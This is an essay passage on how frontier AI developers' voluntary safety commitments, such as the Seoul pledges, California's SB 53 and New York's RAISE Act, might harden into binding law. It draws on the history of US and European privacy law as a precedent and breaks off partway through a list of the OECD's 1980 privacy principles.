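# How voluntary AI safety commitments might harden into binding law

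## What it means for a voluntary commitment to harden into law

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of such promises about safety. One is to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. In September 2025, California turned part of that promise into a statutory duty, and a similar New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

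A non-binding norm hardens into law when its content becomes legally enforceable. A legislature can do this by passing a statute. Existing law, such as the law of negligence, can also apply to a promise that its maker never meant as binding. But some promises remain non-binding for decades, and others lapse.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Soft law refers to norms that guide conduct without the full force of law, such as declarations, guidelines and company pledges. Lawyers disagree about whether the category makes sense. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, cite the legal scholar Jan Klabbers for the strict view that a rule either binds or does not, which would make "soft law" a logical mistake. They reply that this view reflects the position of a judge, who must decide whether a rule applies to a dispute. Negotiators have more choices, since they can write a formally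 binding rule with little content or a detailed rule that isn't binding.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sorts those choices into three measures. Obligation is the extent to which a rule is legally binding, so that conduct can be tested against it through legal procedures. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules. The paper is about relations between states but takes domestic statutes as its model of hard law.

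Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree. The treaty on diplomatic relations makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time", which is about as strong as obligation gets. The articles of the International Monetary Fund also bind its members, but on some points only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Precision ranges from a speed limit to a less specific order not to drive recklessly. Delegation ranges from a forum where the parties only talk, through mediation and arbitration, to a court whose rulings bind.

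Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, also devised a shorthand for scoring obligation, precision and delegation. According to Ricottone's summary of *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a capital letter stands for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one. Fully hard law is [O,P,D], and a binding treaty with vague language and no court to apply it is [O,–,–]. Shaffer and Pollack quote the pair's definition of soft law, which begins as soon as a rule weakens on any one of the measures. Taken literally, that definition makes many statutes partly soft, so it is safer to read the scores as positions on a scale than as a test of what counts as law.

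Abbott and colleagues rank obligation as the most important of the three measures, followed by delegation and then precision. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, shows why precision can come last. It forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase, but courts have built up precedent from which companies can learn what it means. When no court or agency has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the parties it governs usually end up interpreting it themselves.

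### One promise in four legal forms

Suppose a developer promises in a press statement, "we will publish a safety framework and follow it". The statement scores [–,–,–] because no statute requires the framework, the words leave open what it must contain and when it must appear, and the developer alone judges whether it has kept its word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes developers' voluntary commitments in general as ones they revise unilaterally, with no forum before which they must justify a safety decision.

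A developer can also make such a promise to a government, as sixteen organisations did at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is much more exact than a press statement, since it sets a deadline for publishing a safety framework and calls for thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with an explanation of how the company chose them. But the commitments are explicitly voluntary, and the companies' approaches "may evolve" if they give public reasons. This clause resembles the exit clause that Abbott and colleagues found in most arms control treaties, which lets each state judge for itself whether events justify leaving. Governments may receive information under the Seoul text, but none has authority to rule on a breach.

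California's Senate Bill 53 creates the legal duty. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Obligation is now high, but precision has hardly changed. The act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten matters, so the duty is only as exact as the framework the developer writes. Delegation is harder to score. A court can give a binding interpretation, but private parties cannot bring the case, and the act creates no dedicated regulator to make the framework duty more specific. A small *d* seems fair, though a reader who counts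 any court as full delegation would write a capital *D*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds a regulator. The final version gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General others. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint during drafting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act scores [O,p,D], and its precision score (*p*)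 could rise if the new office writes detailed rules.

| Form of the promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Low: no legal duty | Low: contents and date left open | Low: the developer judges itself | [–,–,–] |
| Pledge to governments (Seoul, 2024) | Low: expressly voluntary | Moderate: a deadline and listed contents | Low: governments may receive information | [–,p,–] |
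| Statute without a dedicated regulator (California, 2025) | High: duty with civil penalties | Moderate: ten matters, approach left to the developer | Moderate: courts, but only the Attorney General can sue | [O,p,d] |
| Statute with a regulator and fines (New York, in force 2027) | High: duty with fines | Moderate: rules may add detail | High: an office with rulemaking and enforcement powers | [O,p,D] |

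The changes from the Seoul pledge to the New York act are all in obligation and delegation. The legislatures made the promise enforceable but not much more precise.

Mandatory wording does not reliably indicate any of these scores. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside hard law. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding AI instrument of their own, although France and Germany are in that half only because they rely on EU law, which applies there directly.

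### Legal force and stringency

None of the three measures captures how much a rule requires people to change their behavior. Abbott and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. In their example, drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour understand "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

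California's act has more legal force than the Seoul pledge but requires less of developers on withholding dangerous models. The companies at Seoul committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The act contains no duty to withhold a model. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding on deployment, and then to comply with that description. If a developer's framework includes a promise to withhold a dangerous model, the promise is binding, but the developer may remove it, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

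Bills also lose stringency before enactment. IAPP reports that New York's earlier text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The final version cut the fines and dropped the requirement to publish before release, though it is still stronger than any pledge on obligation and delegation. Whether a promise has become enforceable is therefore a separate question from whether its content has survived.

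### Soft law as a stage or as a rival

On one theory, soft law is a stage on the way to hard law. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, held that soft law "by its very presence" promotes a hardening of international relations. Shaffer and Pollack found versions of the idea in three schools that otherwise agree on little:

- Legal positivists, who identify law with binding rules, regard soft law as second best and value it mainly because it may lead to the real thing.
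- Rationalists explain rules by the interests of those who make them. They expect parties to accept a soft rule when a hard one would cost too much to negotiate, and sometimes to tighten it later.
- Constructivists think that taking part in a common practice changes what the participants want, so that a norm can gather support before anyone proposes to enforce it.

Soft rules are thought to harden into law because working under them builds consensus and shows whether they are practicable before penalties attach to them. The protection of the ozone layer fits this explanation well. States began in 1985 with a binding but very general convention and added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. Abbott and colleagues describe this sequence, but they also mention whaling, where legalization stayed at about the same level, and exchange rates, where it fell. They decline to say whether there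 is a general trend.

Wildeford applied the stage theory to AI in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* in February 2025. Individual companies write internal policies, governments gather these into joint commitments, workable practices become industry best practice, and legislators codify them if too few companies follow or the practice proves insufficient. Wildeford's model is aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory. California's legislature gave much the same account seven months later, in the findings printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It declared that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory. These findings are unusually direct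 evidence for the stage theory, but they are also arguments for a bill, and they can equally support a less flattering reading, in which the statute came because the voluntary practice had fallen short.

The opposing theory treats soft law as a competitor of hard law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states often promote one to weaken the other. They expect this where states disagree over who should bear a rule's burdens, and where several institutions overlap, so that states that lose in one can turn to another. One of their examples is the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing environmental protection. Environmental groups promoted it through non-binding declarations from the 1980s on. The United States opposed its recognition in disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose panels declined to say whether it had become customary law.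 According to Shaffer and Pollack, the panels' decision not to rule on this arguably slowed the principle's passage from soft norm to binding law.

States are the main actors in that theory, though Shaffer and Pollack also describe industry groups that set up lenient labelling schemes to counter stricter ones from campaigners. For AI companies, the relevant form of rivalry is forestalling, in which voluntary action reduces the demand for binding rules. A state that sponsors a rival declaration in a trade dispute wants to undercut a rule that others support, whereas a company that forestalls wants legislators to conclude that no rule is needed, and it may comply fully with its own code while doing so.

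Executive Order 14409, which the US government issued in June 2026, gives both camps some support. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the order as asking developers to voluntarily submit unreleased frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also forbids mandatory licensing, but policy actors immediately called on Congress to make the review compulsory.

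Shaffer and Pollack conclude that the stage theory holds under certain conditions, above all when the powerful players broadly agree on the aims and terms of cooperation. Commitments can also weaken without becoming law or blocking it. Wildeford warns that companies can withdraw at any time, that competitors that spend less on safety gain an advantage, and that AI may not have the decades that aviation had to develop its standards.

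Timing and wording offer the best chance of telling the theories apart. If soft law is a stage on the way to binding law, statutes should borrow from promises that companies already keep, and those companies should have little reason to resist. If companies make promises to forestall legislation, the promises should cluster when legislation looks likely, and lobbyists should cite them as grounds for not legislating.

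### Privacy as a precedent, and its limits

AI commitments are too recent to settle the matter, but privacy law has a record of half a century. The fair information principles, a family of rules on handling personal data first named in a 1973 US report, initially had no legal force of their own. Legislatures in several jurisdictions later wrote them into statute, at different dates and with different omissions. Because the core principles stayed recognisable throughout, researchers can compare places where they hardened with places where they did not, and look for the cause outside the principles' wording. Liu points out that the American fights over privacy, like those over AI today, were partly about whether federal or state law should take priority.

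Liu's comparison of two precedents shows that one alone can mislead. An Obama-era set of privacy principles never became a federal statute, whereas a voluntary cybersecurity framework from 2014 became mandatory for federal agencies in 2017, though it is still voluntary for privately owned critical infrastructure. Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the executive branch controlled the agencies' budgets and audits but had no such hold over private companies handling consumer data. This explanation is plausible, but the cases also differ in subject and in how bitterly the parties disagreed, and two cases are not enough to show which difference mattered.

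A family of cases like privacy can show that soft norms can become statutes, and by what steps, but not how often this happens. Privacy is a well-known precedent partly because so many of its norms became law, and historians write less about codes that went nowhere. The national statutes are also not independent trials, since legislatures borrowed from one another. A government advisory committee wrote the 1973 principles for other people to follow and had no motive to head off a statute, whereas frontier developers write their safety frameworks for themselves and may have such a motive. The privacy record is therefore a better test of the stage theory than of forestalling, except where industry helped write the code.

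## Privacy principles in the United States, 1973 to 2026

In *Fair Information Practices*, Gellman (2025) describes the fair information principles as the policy behind many national privacy laws. Congress made them binding on federal agencies in 1974. It has never made them binding on companies in general, although people inside and outside Congress have repeatedly proposed this since 1973.

### The 1973 report asked for a statute

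Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems because of growing concern about computerised records. It first met in the spring of 1972, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation was its chairman by the time it reported. Its members included state welfare and personnel officials, two state legislators, a trade unionist, the law professor Arthur Miller, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and executives from Xerox Computer Services, a savings and loan association and a medical computing firm. Many members, probably most, saw little urgency at first but changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organisations.

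The committee published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in July 1973. Its reasoning rests on what the members called mutuality. A record about a person usually serves both that person and the organisation that keeps it, so neither should decide alone what goes into it or who sees it. From this the committee derived five principles:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
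2. People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. An organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

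From the start, the committee recommended that Congress enact a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated systems of personal data, in both companies and government, with civil and criminal penalties. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for actual, liquidated and punitive damages, and successful plaintiffs would recover their lawyers' fees. The code would require each organisation to publish a yearly notice of every system it ran, listing the kinds of data, their sources and uses, and the person in charge, and to keep a record of everyone who had access.

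The committee urged private organisations to adopt the safeguards "by whatever means are appropriate", but only until Congress passed the code. Privacy is a less direct precedent for AI commitments than it first appears, because the principles began as a proposal for hard law. They became soft law for most companies because Congress enacted only part of that proposal.

The committee was more cautious about delegation. It called a federal agency that would register or license every system the "strongest" mechanism anyone had suggested. But it thought the systems too numerous and varied for one regulator, doubted that the public would support such an agency, and feared that licensing would obstruct useful applications of computers. It preferred to rely on courts and private lawsuits. It also recommended keeping any existing law that gave people more protection than the code, which would have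 made the code a federal minimum. Congress is still debating whether to rely on private lawsuits and whether to preserve more protective laws.

### How the Privacy Act came to cover only the government

The Senate Committee on Government Operations reported in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) that more than 100 privacy bills were before Congress by September 1974. The most important was S. 3418, sponsored by Senators Sam Ervin, Charles Percy, Edmund Muskie and Abraham Ribicoff. As introduced, it covered every governmental and private organisation that kept a personal information system, and it created a federal board that could order violators to stop. This went further than the 1973 committee, which had not wanted a regulator. Barry Goldwater, one of the Senate's leading conservatives, had his own bill and asked Congress to enact the 1973 committee's recommendations.

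The Watergate scandal increased the pressure for a privacy law, which already had years of evidence behind it and, since 1973, a set of principles ready for drafting. A Senate inquiry into the 1972 presidential campaign had uncovered illegal collection and misuse of information about people who disagreed with government policies, and almost every witness on S. 3418 cited it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called Watergate the "symbolic catalyst" of public interest in privacy. However, the Senate Committee on Government Operations found that the abuses had begun many years before the scandal. Army agents had photographed and taken notes on civilians at churches, campuses and public meetings, and the Army had stored the results in at least four computers. Some federal agencies gave job applicants psychological tests that asked about their religious beliefs and sex lives.

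The Nixon administration would have left more to officials' discretion. Its representative testified that no standard for collecting information could be more precise than asking people "to exercise their very best judgment". The Senate committee rejected this view and wrote into the bill limits on what agencies may collect.

Most companies were removed from the bill. The ACLU had argued for full coverage, pointing out that the five largest credit-reporting companies held files on 54 million people. Business representatives opposed this because of the cost, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already covered part of the field, and because Congress had held too few hearings on private records. Two prominent supporters of privacy legislation also advised delay. Richardson, who had commissioned the 1973 report, agreed that there had been too few hearings. Alan Westin, who had directed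 a National Academy of Sciences study of databanks, thought it impractical and dangerous to regulate "many tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". He wanted a commission to study companies and a body that would lead them to adopt codes voluntarily.

The committee gave lack of time and evidence as its reasons. This is credible, since years of congressional investigation had concentrated on federal agencies and the recent scandals were about government. But the explanation also suited the companies, most of which supported a study or did not oppose one. The committee openly hoped that a privacy commission would induce agencies and industries to adopt their own fair information practices and so "obviate the necessity of enacting many of them into law", meaning the pending bills. Legislators themselves planned for voluntary action to reduce the need for statutes, without any company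 having to propose it.

Congress finished the act in a hurry. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* says both houses passed it in the last week of the session without a conference committee, which usually reconciles two versions of a bill. Committee staff negotiated the final text instead. Ervin and Representative William Moorhead each put an explanation of the compromise into the record, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* notes that the two explanations differ in places. The act became law on 31 December 1974, according to the Library of Congress' *Legislative history of the Privacy Act of 1974*. The Senate's version had included a permanent commission with subpoena power, but the final act created only a temporary study commission.

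The act came seventeen months after the report, which is very fast for a statute of this breadth. The stage theory does not explain that speed, because agencies had no time to build up a voluntary practice for Congress to codify. Muskie (1974), speaking in the Senate that November, gave Ervin much of the credit for what observers were calling the "Privacy Congress". A committed sponsor, a scandal and a finished set of principles appear to have been enough when the law would bind the government itself.

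### The study commission and the private sector

Many people expected the privacy rules to extend to companies next. In April 1975 the National Bureau of Standards cosponsored a three-day conference that discussed federal and state proposals to do this, as EDP Analyzer (1975) reported. Congress had also told the Privacy Protection Study Commission to recommend how far the act's principles should apply outside the federal executive through "legislation, administrative action, or voluntary adoption", as quoted by The IT Law Wiki.

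In *Privacy Issues and the Private Sector*, Ware (1976) described the commission's monthly hearings, each on one segment of private industry, and many spontaneous efforts by companies while the hearings went on. Westin had predicted that a commission would prompt such efforts. They could also have been attempts to forestall regulation, because the companies knew that the commission would soon advise Congress on whether to regulate them.

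The commission delivered *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* to President Jimmy Carter in July 1977. It found that neither law nor technology gave people the tools to protect their interests in the records organisations kept about them. One of its examples was Mitchell Miller, a Georgia businessman whose banks gave Treasury agents copies of his checks and statements without telling him. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in those records, which belonged to the banks. The commission took this to mean that anyone, public or private, could see a customer's bank records if the bank agreed.

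Even so, the commission advised against extending the Privacy Act to all companies. It recommended separate measures for each kind of record, with chapters of its report on consumer credit, bank deposits, mailing lists, insurance, employment and medical care. It mostly wanted legislation for credit and insurance, but left employers largely to voluntary action. This approach allowed rules to fit each industry, but each set of rules needed its own bill and sponsors and had to get past opposition from the industry concerned. Congress passed few of them. The *Miller* decision did lead to a statute in 1978, but that law, like the Privacy Act, binds the government, restricting federal agencies' access to bank records.

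### The FTC measures self-regulation

Commercial websites made privacy an issue again in the 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, began studying online privacy in 1995. It condensed the fair information principles into four for websites. A site should tell consumers what it does with their data (notice), let them refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct the data (access), and keep the data accurate and safe (security).

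In March 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that 92% of a sample of 674 US commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. It also reviewed trade associations' guidelines for their members, which generally encouraged notice and some choice but left out access, security and any means of enforcement.

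The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, which asked Congress for a law on children's data. Of 212 children's sites in the survey, 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Within months Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids sites from collecting identifying information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. A year later the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required financial companies to send their customers privacy notices. Like the Fair Credit Reporting Act before them, each of these laws covers one group or industry. Congress could evidently bind companies where the harm was specific, but narrow laws also meet fewer opponents.

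For everyone else, the FTC gave self-regulation more time. In 1998 it told Congress that it might need more authority unless industry produced broad and effective programs. In 1999 Mary Culnan of Georgetown University surveyed a sample of the busiest websites and found many more privacy disclosures, though only 10% touched on all four principles. A majority of the commissioners again advised against legislation.

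The FTC's staff repeated the exercise in February and March 2000. They examined a random sample of 335 sites from a list of the busiest US commercial sites, as well as 91 of the 100 busiest. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports the results.

| Finding in 2000 | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collect personal identifying information | 97% | 99% |
| Post at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
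| Meet the notice and choice standards | 41% | 60% |
| Meet all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Display the seal of a self-regulatory program | 8% | 45% |

In these figures, companies adopted the easiest part of the principles first. Nearly every site had posted something about privacy, but only a fifth of the random sample met all four principles even in part. The rise in disclosures since 1998, from 14% to 88%, overstates the change, because the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites and the later one only busy sites. Among the most popular sites, the share with disclosures rose from 71% to 100%. Both surveys measured what sites disclosed, and could not show whether companies did what they had posted.

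In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a general privacy law. Under its proposal, the statute would set out the four principles in broad terms and an agency would write detailed rules. The FTC could already act against a company that broke its own posted policy, but had no general power to make a company adopt one. It also wanted industry programs to continue under the law. It argued mainly that those programs, after several years of official encouragement, had not brought the rest of the market up to the standard of industry leaders. California's legislature gave a similar reason in 2025 for making AI safety frameworks mandatory.

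### The reversal of 2001

The request lasted less than a year and a half. Timothy Muris became chairman of the FTC in June 2001, and that October he said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (2001) that it was "too soon to conclude" that anyone could draft a workable general law. He accepted that legislation might increase consumers' confidence and make rules consistent across the states, but his objection was practical. Banks had just sent out what he called "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices" under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, and a broad law based on notices might do no better. Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) quotes another argument from the speech, that consumers would ultimately pay for compliance.

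Muris instead offered to enforce existing law, with 50% more resources for privacy and a national do-not-call list for telemarketing. He spoke three weeks after the 11 September attacks but did not cite them as a reason to postpone privacy legislation. CBS News (2001) reported that the chairman considered national security outside the agency's jurisdiction.

Muris also cited companies' voluntary efforts, calling industry's response to consumer concerns "impressive". He said that 2% of sites had some form of privacy notice in 1998 and that virtually all of the most popular ones did by 2000. The first figure is wrong. In the 1998 survey, 14% of commercial sites gave some notice and 2% had a comprehensive policy. He also compared all sites in 1998 with only the most popular ones in 2000. Counting notices made self-regulation look successful, but in 2000 the FTC had counted the sites that met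 all four principles and judged self-regulation inadequate.

Sheila Anthony objected at once. In the *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001), she supported the extra enforcement but said Muris had not made the case for abandoning the earlier recommendation, since the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate". Anthony had been in the 2000 majority of three with Mozelle Thompson and the previous chairman, Robert Pitofsky, and the vote was close enough that a single change of membership could undo that majority.

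The episode fits the stage theory poorly. A soft norm had spread, and the FTC had measured where it fell short and asked for a statute to cover the companies that lagged behind. Forestalling explains part of the outcome, because companies posted their notices while the FTC was openly considering a law, and Muris then counted those notices in industry's favour. But there is no evidence that the notices were decisive. Muris relied mostly on the costs and difficulty of legislating, and Congress had not acted on the FTC's request even before the chairman changed.

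### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012, the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, the next general proposal from the executive branch. Its seven principles were individual control, transparency, respect for the context in which people gave their data, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. The administration asked Congress to enact them. Meanwhile, the Department of Commerce would bring companies and consumer groups together to write voluntary codes of conduct, which the FTC could enforce against companies that adopted them.

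The attempt to pursue voluntary codes and legislation together made little progress on either. The talks produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps in 2013. In June 2015 consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition because companies would not accept that they should generally obtain consent before identifying people in public. Participants who expected no statute had little reason to agree to anything against their interests.

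The administration had released a draft bill that February. It would have replaced many state rules, barred private lawsuits, and protected companies that followed an approved code of conduct. Privacy advocates thought it too weak and business groups thought it too burdensome, so it had almost no supporters outside the White House, and Congress did not take it up. The failure fits Liu's point that the executive branch had no leverage over private companies. Disputes over state law and private lawsuits, both of which the draft addressed, have stopped every general privacy bill since.

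### The states legislate

California was the first state to pass a comprehensive consumer privacy law. Its voters had added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and that right applies against businesses as well as government. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy law on the November ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable statute first, and the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June, on the last day he could withdraw the measure.

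The act lets consumers find out what a business has collected about them, have it deleted, and forbid its sale. They can sue only over certain data breaches, and the state enforces the rest. Companies had a strong reason to accept the act over the ballot measure, because legislators can amend an ordinary statute far more easily than a law that voters have adopted. The measure thus led companies to accept legislation rather than forestall it. In 2020, voters approved a second measure from Mactaggart that strengthened the act and created a dedicated privacy agency.

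Virginia followed in 2021 with a law that only its Attorney General can enforce, and most later states also ruled out private lawsuits. The news agency IANS counted 22 state laws in June 2026 (*US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, 2026). *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that new comprehensive laws will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027, and a more expansive one in Vermont in 2028. States are also tightening their existing laws. Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have added restrictions on matters such as precise location data, facial recognition and children's data. Delaware will require businesses to investigate the third parties they pass personal data to.

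The principles became binding law for many American companies about half a century after the 1973 report, one state at a time. In 1974, business representatives asked to be left out of the federal law. But a company that now faces a different statute in each state may prefer a single federal one, provided that it replaces the state laws.

### Preemption, lawsuits and the federal stalemate

Supporters of a national standard therefore mainly want federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption is also the main threat to states with stronger rules. The second dispute is over whether individuals should have the right to sue, called a private right of action. The four main federal proposals since 2015 have combined preemption and the right to sue in different ways.

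| Proposal | Effect on state privacy laws | Private lawsuits | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act (draft, 2015) | Replaces many | No | Draft only |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Replaces most, with exceptions | Limited, after a delay | Approved by a House committee |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Replaces most | Yes | Stalled in a House committee |
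| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Replaces comprehensive laws | No | Subcommittee hearing |

As a compromise, the bills of 2022 and 2024 would have given one side a national standard and the other side private lawsuits. The 2022 bill came closest to passing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote. Quinlan writes incorrectly that it never advanced out of committee. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of the bills' failures to legislators from California and other states who would not give up their states' privacy laws.

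Two committee chairs from opposite parties, Maria Cantwell in the Senate and Cathy McMorris Rodgers in the House, tried again in 2024. According to Quinlan, their bill would have overridden even stronger state protections, such as Illinois's biometric data law. Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring* concludes that the attempt showed bipartisan agreement was possible in concept but likely to break down over preemption and enforcement.

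The current bill would replace state privacy laws without allowing private lawsuits in return. John Joyce introduced it on 22 April 2026, and Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, describe it as the result of a working group that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee, set up in February 2025. It borrows common consumer rights from the state laws, but IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* lists several things it lacks, including private lawsuits, mandatory assessments of risky data processing, and a universal opt-out mechanism. State regulators could enforce it, but a company would first get at least 45 days to correct an alleged violation, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*.

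Supporters say that one standard would spare businesses, especially small ones, from following 22 different laws. "We're competing with China to innovate," Guthrie added, according to IANS. Democrats prefer a federal floor, which would leave states free to respond to new technology, and have supported private lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Twenty-two statutes do impose repeated compliance costs, but a weak federal law that displaced them would take away protections that people in those states already have.

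The two sides showed no sign of moving closer in 2026. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) wrote in April that the bill departed significantly from earlier bipartisan attempts and deepened the divisions a successful bill would have to overcome. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) pictured witnesses from a software trade association, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, a privacy advocacy group and a law firm at a House subcommittee hearing on 3 June. Quinlan describes a pronounced party divide at the hearing over whether federal law should eliminate stronger state protections.

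By late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP put the chance of a comprehensive law by year's end at "vanishingly small". Few legislative days remained, no bipartisan privacy bill had momentum, and Congress had other priorities, including catastrophic AI risk. The SECURE Data Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, though he expects it to influence later bills.

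On 3 December 2026 Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act, a bill on the government's own records. The press release, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), describes it as a way for Americans to hold the Administration accountable for how it treats their personal data, which was also the purpose of the Privacy Act of 1974.

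## Trade pressure and the spread of privacy statutes

Most national legislatures, unlike Congress, have passed a general privacy law that covers companies. Trade pressure was probably the main reason. Countries with privacy statutes restrict exports of personal data to countries without them, and other countries pass their own so that their companies can keep receiving the data. This pressure has little to do with how well voluntary codes were working. It cannot explain the earliest statutes, because no such restrictions existed before them.

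### The first statutes

The West German state of Hesse adopted the world's first data protection law in October 1970, according to the calendar of the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators. Lloyd (1988), in *Data Processing and Individual Freedom*, gives two reasons for the law. Germans had learned from the Second World War how useful harmless-looking records could be to a totalitarian government, and the Hessian authorities needed the public to trust the computers they were introducing. Sweden passed the first national law, the Data Act, in 1973. The state kept large population registers, and the public had long been able to inspect official records, even of people's incomes. The Act extended this tradition of openness and accountability to computer files, including those of companies.

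West Germany passed a federal privacy law in 1977, and France followed in January 1978, four years after *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link French government files through a single identification number. Denmark, Norway, Austria and Luxembourg passed their own by the end of the 1970s.

In Europe in the 1970s, non-binding texts appeared alongside these laws, whereas the stage theory predicts that soft law comes first. A British committee proposed voluntary principles in 1972, two years after Hesse passed its law, and Sweden passed its act two months before the American report of July 1973. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, adopted resolutions on private data banks in 1973 and on public ones in 1974, but let each member decide how to carry them out. A government drafting a bill in 1977 could therefore borrow from its neighbours' statutes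 as well as from guidelines.

Companies could avoid the new laws by sending their data abroad. Lloyd repeats a report that a consumer products company rented a house straddling the border of two European countries so that it could keep its computer tapes on whichever side suited it. Legislators responded with export controls. *Transborder Data Flow* (1982) describes laws that prohibited exports of personal data under specified conditions. But blocking a transfer also kept the processing work at home, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a government was protecting privacy or jobs.

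### The OECD Guidelines and Convention 108

Two international organisations tried to settle the matter at the same time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) deals with trade and economic policy, and its members included the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan as well as western European countries. In 1978 it appointed a group of experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. The OECD adopted the group's guidelines on 23 September 1980, as a recommendation with no binding force. They contain eight principles:

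1. **Collection limitation.** Organisations should collect data lawfully and fairly, within limits and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
2. **Data quality.** Data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
3. **Purpose specification.** An organisation should state its purposes no later than when it collects the data.
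4. **Use limitation.** It should not use or disclose data for other purposes without consent or legal authority.
5. **Security safeguards.** It should take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access and misuse.
6. **Openness.** People should be able to find out what data exist, what they are mainly for and who controls them.
7. **Individual participation.** People should be able to see data about themselves, challenge them and have errors corrected.
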